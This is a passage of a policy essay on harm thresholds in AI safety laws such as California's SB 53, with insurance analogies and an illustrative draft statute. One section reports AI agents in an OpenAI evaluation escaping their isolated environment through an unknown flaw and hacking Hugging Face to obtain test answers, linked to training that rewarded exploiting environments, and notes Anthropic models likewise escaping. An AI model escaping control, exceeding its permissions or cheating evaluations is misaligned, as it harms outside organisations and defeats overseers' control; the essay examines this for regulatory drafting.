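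In April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260, according to Insurance Journal (2023). GAO reported in *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020) that the insurance losses that counted under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act came to only $2.1 million. Much of the harm to people didn't count, because the Act excludes health and life insurance.

At the time, certification also required the agreement of the Secretary of State and the Attorney General. The Treasury reviewed the bombing internally but never announced the review or certified the attack. A spokesperson told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, by email that the Treasury Secretary had not determined that the bombing was an "act of terrorism" under the Act. GAO found that some people in the insurance industry still didn't know whether the bombing had failed the loss test or the intent test.

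Businesses that had bought terrorism cover generally couldn't use it, because their policies required certification. WGBH reported that one of them cancelled its cover after a $9,000 claim was denied. The threshold arguably helped some businesses that had declined the cover. Their ordinary policies generally excluded terrorism, but insurers had a weaker reason to apply the exclusion because the Treasury hadn't certified the attack. A Chicago lawyer told Risk & Insurance that the lack of certification was "a win for policyholders", particularly small businesses.

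Even with certification, the government would have paid nothing, because its share began only when industry losses passed $100 million. The $5 million threshold mattered in Boston mainly because insurers had copied the federal definition into private contracts. Insurers could do the same with an AI law's harm threshold. If they excluded any "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines it, whether a hospital recovers its losses from a cyberattack could depend on a number that legislators chose for safety plans.

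In June 2026, Legal Newsline quoted the sponsor of a bill to renew the program as saying that it had never received a claim. The House version would raise the certification threshold to $10 million for attacks from 2029. The Senate passed a version in September that keeps the program's core structure, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*. Neither version would cover another attack with losses like Boston's.

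In both of these cases, the threshold measured only part of the harm. The evacuation around Three Mile Island didn't count unless enough radiation had escaped, and most of the injuries in Boston didn't count at all. But these cases don't prove that fixed thresholds usually fail. An attack on the scale of September 11 would easily pass the $5 million threshold, and Congress could reasonably decide not to share smaller losses.

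### The Hugging Face breach

AI laws were tested in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block this behaviour and put the agents in an isolated environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

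KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the evaluation. OpenAI said the agents had also entered accounts on other services, including two that they only read.

The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, so it did not reach the level of harm in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The agents' conduct was still the kind the definition covers, because they had evaded their developer's control and attacked another company without supervision.

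It was less clear whether the breach met the lower threshold for reporting a "critical safety incident." Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The breach could therefore qualify only under the fourth, which requires that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a controlled environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. They are less sure that the agents deceived OpenAI, and most doubtful that the breach showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, because it fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

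That last doubt may be too generous to OpenAI, because agents that can find an unknown flaw and break into an outside company have shown some of the main skills that a much larger attack would require. Deception looks harder to establish. It would require that the agents deceived their own developer, not just Hugging Face, and breaking through a barrier doesn't in itself amount to hiding the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's later investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This helps explain why the agents cheated, but it doesn't show that they concealed it.

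California said OpenAI didn't have to report the breach because it fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, according to a September article, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). No other official determination under these laws appears to be public. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so there would be the same doubts there about whether the breach qualifies.

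Pho also reports that SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill's harm threshold wouldn't have made much difference, because in June 2024 it required a cyberattack to cause $500 million in damage or mass casualties, and the breach caused neither. Wiener's argument must therefore rest on the bill's other duties.

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes violations of fundamental rights, so it might have covered the hack. If the agents had unlawfully exposed European users' personal data, OpenAI might have had to report the hack even though nobody was hurt.

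OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This trigger doesn't depend on a number of deaths or a dollar amount, and it closely matches the Hugging Face breach. It would probably also cover the incident Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models escaped their test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations. If those breaches injured nobody, Anthropic could make the same arguments against reporting them under the current law.

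Other authorities could act without an amendment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company reported the breach to law enforcement. In August, Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI. A subpoena can force a company to provide far more detail than SB 53's incident report, which requires little more than a date and a short description. A subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

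### Four invented events

The Hugging Face breach tests only one part of California's SB 53. In each of four other hypothetical events, a frontier model carries out a cyberattack without human supervision. SB 53 lists this conduct, so the result depends on the harm. It also depends on whether the developer lost control of the model or a criminal told it to attack.

| Event | Harm above the catastrophic-risk threshold? | Report due if the developer lost control? | Report due if a criminal gave the order? |
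|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate attacks, each killing 40 people | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Ten-day regional power failure: 20 deaths, $300 million in property damage, $20 billion in lost output | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| One attack that seriously injures 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server breach with no injuries and little damage | No | Only with deception | Only with deception |

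"Deception" here means a model deceiving its developer in the way SB 53 describes. A model acting on a criminal's orders could also deceive its developer this way, and the developer would then have to report any of the four events.

Five attacks could kill 200 people in total without any one of them killing more than 50. A court might treat them as one incident if they all came on the same morning, but probably not if they were months apart. The NRC's phrase "one or more related happenings" would make it easier to count linked attacks together.

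The power failure costs more than $20 billion and still falls below both thresholds. Its 20 deaths are 40 percent of California's figure of 50, and its $300 million in property damage is 30 percent of the state's property figure. Even if the law added these percentages, the total would be only 70 percent. Most of the loss is in output, and goods that a factory never made don't normally count as damaged property. A lawyer might argue that the factory's owners lost the use of their property. The Price-Anderson rules expressly count "loss of use of affected property", but SB 53 doesn't, so the argument would be harder to win in California.

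The result could also change if officials looked for injuries. A ten-day power failure would probably harm people who rely on medical equipment at home. If 31 people were seriously injured in addition to the 20 who died, the total would be 51, and the event would qualify even if no one counted the lost output.

Sixty serious injuries would meet California's threshold even if nobody died, because it counts deaths and serious injuries together. But if a court decided that ten of the injuries weren't serious, the remaining 50 would not be enough, since the threshold is more than 50. California's combined count works better than the threshold for terrorism insurance. An attack with the same casualties as the Boston Marathon bombing would meet California's threshold if 48 of the survivors had serious injuries, whatever the insurance losses.

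A server breach that harms no one is not a catastrophe, and few people would want the law to call it one. Oddly, the reporting rule also excludes most such breaches. For example, if thieves stole a frontier model's weights, the theft wouldn't be a critical safety incident until it led to a death or injury.

### How far the word "risk" closes the gaps

The results above depend on harm that has already happened, but a developer must also plan for foreseeable and material risks of a larger disaster, even if earlier attacks fell below the threshold.

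This helps a great deal with the five attacks, because a developer can't know in advance that each one will kill exactly 40 people. Suppose each attack independently has a 1-in-4 chance of killing more than 50. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 percent. That is surely a material risk, so the developer would have to address it even though all five attacks stayed below the threshold.

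The word "risk" makes near misses relevant for the same reason. The Hugging Face breach did little damage, but it is evidence of what the same agents could do to a hospital or a power company. A developer that ignored it would struggle to claim later that a serious attack was unforeseeable.

Forward-looking wording helps less with the power failure. A model that cuts off a region's electricity in mild weather might kill far more people in January, and the developer should plan for that. But an attack that would cost $20 billion in output while killing few people and damaging little property falls outside the definition, even if it is certain to happen. Forward-looking wording can correct for luck in how much harm occurs, but it doesn't add new kinds of harm to the definition. Similarly, the NRC's rules at the time of Three Mile Island covered doses that people "could have" received and damage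 that "probably will" result, but the test still began with radiation.

Another gap is in incident reporting, where only the deception category refers to increased risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that even this category puts the steps in the wrong order. A company has to know that an incident shows increased risk before it must report, but officials often can't judge the risk without the information in the report.

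The state's one other way to find out is through the risk summaries that large developers send it, which cover internal use of their models, according to the digest of *SB 53*. OpenAI was using its models internally when they attacked Hugging Face, so it might include the breach in a later summary. But it would do so only if it considered the breach relevant to catastrophic risk, and the state could receive the summary well after Hugging Face had told the public.

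## How to draft separate clauses for partial and total harm

A power failure that costs a region $20 billion can fall below California's thresholds because SB 53 counts casualties and damaged property, not lost services. A partial-harm clause could cover it. It is harder to give that clause a meaning distinct from that of a whole-system clause, which Congress failed to do for endangered species.

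The *House Legislative Counsel's Manual on Drafting Style* (Hussey and Forstater, 1995) tells the lawyers who write bills for House members to cut idle words, use one word for one idea, and split complicated sentences. It warns that a complicated sentence often contains "an unresolved policy issue". The phrase "throughout all or a significant portion of its range" contained at least three: how large a significant portion had to be, whether the whole species had to depend on that portion, and whether protection applied only within it.

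### Name the population or system

A percentage threshold means little unless the statute names the population it is measured against. Suppose a cyberattack cuts off electricity to 2 million people. They might be 20 percent of a state's residents, 40 percent of a region's, or about 0.6 percent of the country's. If the statute refers only to "the population", the developer will argue that this means the country's population, and the regulator will argue that it means the region's.

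The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) lists scope first among its drafting questions, with examples such as whether a policy for the states also applies to the territories. For an AI law, drafters would have to decide whether "residents" includes students and prisoners, and whose figures to use. Electricity companies count accounts, not people. If an outage cuts off a million household accounts in a state of 10 million people, it affects 25 percent of residents at 2.5 people per household but only 19 percent at 1.9, so the assumed household size determines whether the outage meets a 20 percent threshold.

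A threshold set as a share of one named population can miss a disaster that crosses that population's boundary. If an attack cuts power to 1.5 million people in each of two neighbouring states of 10 million, 3 million people lose power but neither state reaches a 20 percent threshold. A federal law could avoid this by measuring the share of customers who lose power across one interconnected grid.

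### Define the portion

Drafters can define the portion by count, percentage, function or geography.

| Definition | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count, such as 2 million residents | Disputes about what the whole is | Cannot apply in a state with fewer residents than that |
| Percentage, such as 20 percent of residents | A threshold that covers an ever smaller share as the population grows | Leaves out very large outages in large states |
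| Function, such as power to half of a state's emergency departments | Overlooking a small part that many people rely on | Someone has to decide which functions matter |
| Geography, such as any one county | Delay while officials count people in an emergency | Treats Los Angeles County, with nearly 10 million residents, like Alpine County, with fewer than 2,000 |

Geography is the weakest measure on its own because people, like animals, cluster in some places. Drafters of an AI law can largely avoid this problem by measuring harm by the number of people affected instead of the area of land.

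Whichever measure they choose, drafters should avoid the word "significant". Hussey and Forstater advise inventing and defining a term when the available words "carry with them too much baggage", and "significant portion" carries a lot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a bill's definition controls even if the term normally means something else. But a strange definition still confuses people. The Office of the Federal Register's *Definitions* gives the example of a rule that defines "airplane" to include a hot-air balloon. Calling a 20 percent power cut a "collapse" would cause similar confusion, so "partial loss" is a less dramatic but safer term.

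The verb in the definition also matters, because in federal drafting "means" introduces a complete list and "includes" an open one. If a partial loss "includes" a power cut to 20 percent of residents, a court could decide that a cut to 12 percent also counts, and the parties would again be arguing about how large a portion has to be. Using "means" prevents this, but it also excludes kinds of harm that nobody foresaw.

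### Keep the portion separate from the fate of the whole

Federal courts twice rejected definitions that made a portion of a species' range significant only if the whole species depended on it. Drafters can avoid implying this requirement by leaving out terms such as "viable" and "essential to the whole".

A partial-harm clause can also come to depend on total harm through a definition elsewhere in the bill. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss "would have a debilitating effect" on security, public health or safety "in the state". If a partial-harm clause used that definition, a developer could argue that one county's water system didn't qualify because the rest of the state would still function. "In the state" probably means anywhere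 in the state, but drafters could prevent the argument by listing water systems in the definition.

The statute should then state expressly that the partial-harm clause applies whether or not the rest of the population is in danger. This statement is redundant if the definition is sound, but without it a developer's lawyer could argue that partial harm must be nearly as grave as the total harm named beside it.

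The sentence belongs in the operative text, not in a statement of purpose. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel discourages purpose statements that only summarise a bill, because courts may read meaning into any difference between the summary and the bill's rules.

Drafters also have to use this disclaimer consistently. Hussey and Forstater warn that writing "but is not limited to" after "includes" in one place invites misreadings wherever the words are missing. Similarly, if a statute said that a loss of electricity counts even when the whole state is not in danger, but didn't say the same about water, a court might infer that a loss of water counts only when the whole state is in danger.

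The main drawback of making the clause independent is that it will cover outages that most of the state barely notices. Legislators are unlikely to accept that if every such outage can lead to a shutdown.

### Give each clause its own consequence

A power cut that affects every resident also meets a partial-harm threshold of 20 percent, so the total-harm clause needs its own consequence. For example, partial harm could lead to a report and total harm to a shutdown. In the 2022 Act, two of the overlapping levels of disaster have their own consequences.

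The consequences should differ in strength as well as in where they apply. Switching off a model only in the affected region would not stop it from attacking the region's grid from a distant data centre. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), drafted for Representative Ted Lieu, includes better intermediate steps, including slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the operations that rely on it to an earlier version.

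A shutdown can also cause harm, for instance if hospitals use the model to schedule staff. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether shutting a model down could disrupt critical infrastructure, and Lieu's bill would require the government to consider the same risk when writing its shutdown rules.

The cost of separate consequences is that a company facing a shutdown will argue that the harm was only partial.

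Drafters could remove the overlap by adding an upper bound. For example, they could define a partial loss as one that affects at least 20 percent of residents, "except that such term does not include" a statewide loss. Hussey and Forstater recommend that wording for exceptions. It keeps the partial-harm clause from making the whole-system clause redundant, but it can produce absurd results. A developer accused of failing to report a partial loss could defend itself by proving that its model had cut off the entire state. And if an outage grew from 30 percent of residents on Monday to everyone on Tuesday, the duty to report it as a partial loss would end on Tuesday.

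Drafters could fix this by repeating every duty from the partial-harm clause in the whole-system clause, but giving the two clauses different consequences achieves the same thing in fewer words. An upper bound makes more sense in a schedule of fines, where each event should fall into only one band.

### Decide which events to add together

Suppose a model attacks five cities over three weeks. Each city has 500,000 residents and loses power for four days. In a state of 10 million, each attack affects 5 percent of residents, but together they affect 25 percent. Without an aggregation rule, a developer could treat the attacks as five small events.

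SB 1047's final text covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", which would help here, although the bill didn't define "series". The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its model bill, measures harm "per event or over any 12-month period". Because the period can be any 12 months, harm from attacks in December and the following January can be counted together.

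The institute's rule is simple because nobody has to prove that the events are connected, but it could combine a hundred unrelated deaths involving one popular model. Strict liability applies once the total is high enough, so whether a victim's family had to prove fault could depend on how many other people died in the months before or after. A narrower rule would add together only events that share a plan, an instruction or a software flaw. Regulators would then have to prove the connection, which may be difficult if the developer holds most of the evidence.

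The rule must also specify how officials add up hours without power. If three towns each lose power for a day, nobody has been without it for 72 hours, but a carelessly written rule could treat the three days as one 72-hour outage. To prevent this, officials should add up the hours for each resident separately and then count the residents who reach 72.

### A model for illustration

The following text is only an illustration and comes from no bill or enacted law.

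> (a) Partial loss. If a developer learns that its frontier model has materially contributed to a partial loss, or is likely to, the developer shall report this to the Director within 24 hours. The Director may order the developer to disable the capability involved.
>
> (b) Statewide loss. If the Director finds that a frontier model has materially contributed to a statewide loss, or is likely to, the Director may order the developer to shut the model down.
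>
> (c) Definitions. In this section:
>
> (1) "Partial loss" means the loss of an essential service by at least 20 percent of the state's residents for at least 72 hours.
>
> (2) "Statewide loss" means the loss of an essential service by at least 95 percent of the state's residents while they have no working substitute.
>
> (3) "Essential service" means electricity, piped water or emergency medical care.
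>
> (d) Independence. Subsection (a) applies whether or not the loss threatens any other resident, and whether or not subsection (b) also applies.
>
> (e) Linked events. In measuring a partial loss, the Director shall count each resident who loses the service for a total of at least 72 hours in any 30-day period because of events that share a plan, an instruction or a software flaw.

The definition of a statewide loss uses 95 percent because a test requiring total loss could fail if one town with its own generators still had power. It has no 72-hour minimum, since a state with no electricity and no substitute shouldn't have to wait three days before the Director can act. In both clauses, the words "or is likely to" allow action on the first day of an outage, though they will lead to some argument about forecasts.

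The text also refers to "an essential service" in the singular. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel shows the danger of plurals with the rule "Drivers may not run red lights", which leaves unclear whether one driver who runs one light has broken it. If the text referred to "losses of essential services", a developer could argue that at least two services had to fail.

### Testing the model

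In a state of 10 million people, 20 percent is 2 million residents and 95 percent is 9.5 million. We assume that a frontier model materially contributed to each event in the table and that nobody expected the loss to spread further or last longer than it did.

| Event | Partial loss? | Statewide loss? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million residents lose electricity for ten days | Yes | No |
| All residents lose piped water for five days, but tankers supply everyone | Yes | No |
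| All residents lose electricity for five days with no substitute | Yes | Yes |
| All residents lose electricity for 12 hours with no substitute | No | Yes |
| 1.9 million residents lose piped water for a month | No | No |

The first event is the regional power failure that probably fell below SB 53's thresholds. It easily qualifies under the model text because it affects 25 percent of residents for 240 hours. The developer must report the failure even if the AI model was following a criminal's orders, whereas SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report in that case. The Director can order the developer to disable the AI model's hacking capability but can't shut down the whole AI model unless a statewide loss becomes likely.

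The five-day blackout meets both clauses. If the legislature deleted the whole-system clause, the Director could still disable a capability but could not shut the model down. If it deleted the partial-harm clause, the Director would have no power over the regional failure, and the developer wouldn't have to report it.

Each clause also covers an event that the other does not, since the regional failure counts only as a partial loss and the 12-hour blackout counts only as a statewide one. Both clauses would therefore pass the deletion test from *Pulsifer* even if they had the same consequences.

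The 12-hour blackout also shows a weakness, because a shutdown order might seem excessive if power is already back and the fault is easy to fix. The word "may" lets the Director decide against an order, but a cautious legislature could require an outage of at least six hours. Lawyers would also argue about what counts as a working substitute, such as whether the state has one if a third of households own generators. Drafters could require the substitute to reach a fixed share of residents, though they would then have to justify that number too.

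The result for the last event in the table is harder to accept. A month without piped water for 1.9 million people is surely worse than three days without it for 2 million, but it falls below the threshold. Drafters could reduce this problem by measuring harm in resident-days, the number of residents multiplied by the number of days without water. Three days for 2 million people is 6 million resident-days, while a month for 1.9 million is about 57 million. But drafters would also need to set a minimum number of residents, or a village of 1,000 people could reach 6 million resident-days after about 16 years without water.

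The percentage also makes the result depend on the state's population. California has about 39 million residents, so the same regional power failure would affect only about 6 percent of them, far below the 20 percent threshold. A threshold of 20 percent or 2 million residents, whichever is fewer, would cover the failure in both states and could still be met in a small state.

### Who may update the figures

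Computing thresholds may go out of date faster than any other figure. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in four years with an eighth as many, well below California's threshold.

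California reviews annually who its law covers, and its Department of Technology must send the first recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Drafters could also apply the last two questions to harm thresholds, since outsiders could check a count of homes without power much more easily than a company's estimate of catastrophic risk.

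However, the department can only recommend changes, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the legislature can adopt them. According to the September committee analysis of *SB 53*, an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the annual review to address opponents' concerns. This keeps the decision with elected officials, but they can ignore the recommendations for years. Legislators could add "catastrophic risk" to the definitions under review in one line.

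Agency rulemaking can be faster. SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency reset the computing threshold by regulation starting in 2027, with the approval of a new board. If the agency missed its deadline, the threshold in the statute would have stayed in force until it acted. That fallback prevents the kind of delay holding up the federal duty to report cyberattacks.

Lieu's bill has only part of this protection. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and then every year. The bill supplies starting definitions, but companies would not have to maintain a way to shut their models down until the Secretary issued a separate rule. Only Congress could change the bill's thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million. That division is sensible because technical experts can judge which systems are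 powerful but have no special authority to decide how many deaths are too many.

Automatic indexing updates a dollar threshold without a new decision. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million damage threshold every year for changes in California's consumer prices, rounded to the nearest $100. With annual inflation of 3 percent, the threshold would have reached about $672 million after ten years. Indexing keeps a dollar threshold from covering smaller and smaller disasters as prices rise, but it can't correct a figure that was wrong from the start. It also can't update a threshold based on a count of deaths or a list of essential services.

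The illustrative model has no dollar thresholds, so it doesn't need to be adjusted for inflation. The legislature could keep control of the 20 and 95 percent figures and let an agency add services to the list after public comment. For example, if most residents came to depend on an AI system for medical advice, the agency could add that service without waiting for a new statute. But every addition would widen the Director's power to order a shutdown, so legislators might reserve the right to block additions.

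### Does a second clause only add litigation?

Critics of paired clauses can argue that it would be simpler for a legislature to write one clause with a low threshold and tell the regulator to match the response to the harm. The emergency power in Lieu's bill works roughly this way. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", from cutting off users to a complete shutdown.

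On this view, a separate clause for statewide loss adds protection for almost nobody, but it gives developers more terms, such as "working substitute", that they could contest during an emergency. The long dispute over "a significant portion" supports the critics.

If both clauses of a statute have the same consequence, the critics are right that the total-harm clause is unnecessary. Drafters should delete it and keep the partial-harm clause, much as Hussey and Forstater advise deleting idle words. A short statewide outage may deserve separate treatment, but drafters could cover it by adding a shorter time limit to the partial-harm clause.

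The objection is weaker when one of the consequences is a shutdown, because a single clause only moves the dispute to what counts as "proportionate". Under Lieu's bill, a developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The judges would then have to decide whether ten deaths justified switching off a model that millions of people use. They could decide much more easily whether 95 percent of a state's residents had lost electricity.

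Using both clauses can also increase protection. A legislature that reserves shutdowns for statewide losses has less reason to define the portion narrowly than the Services had under the Endangered Species Act. It can set the partial-harm threshold low enough to cover 2.5 million people without power, because the immediate result of crossing it is a report and perhaps the loss of one capability.
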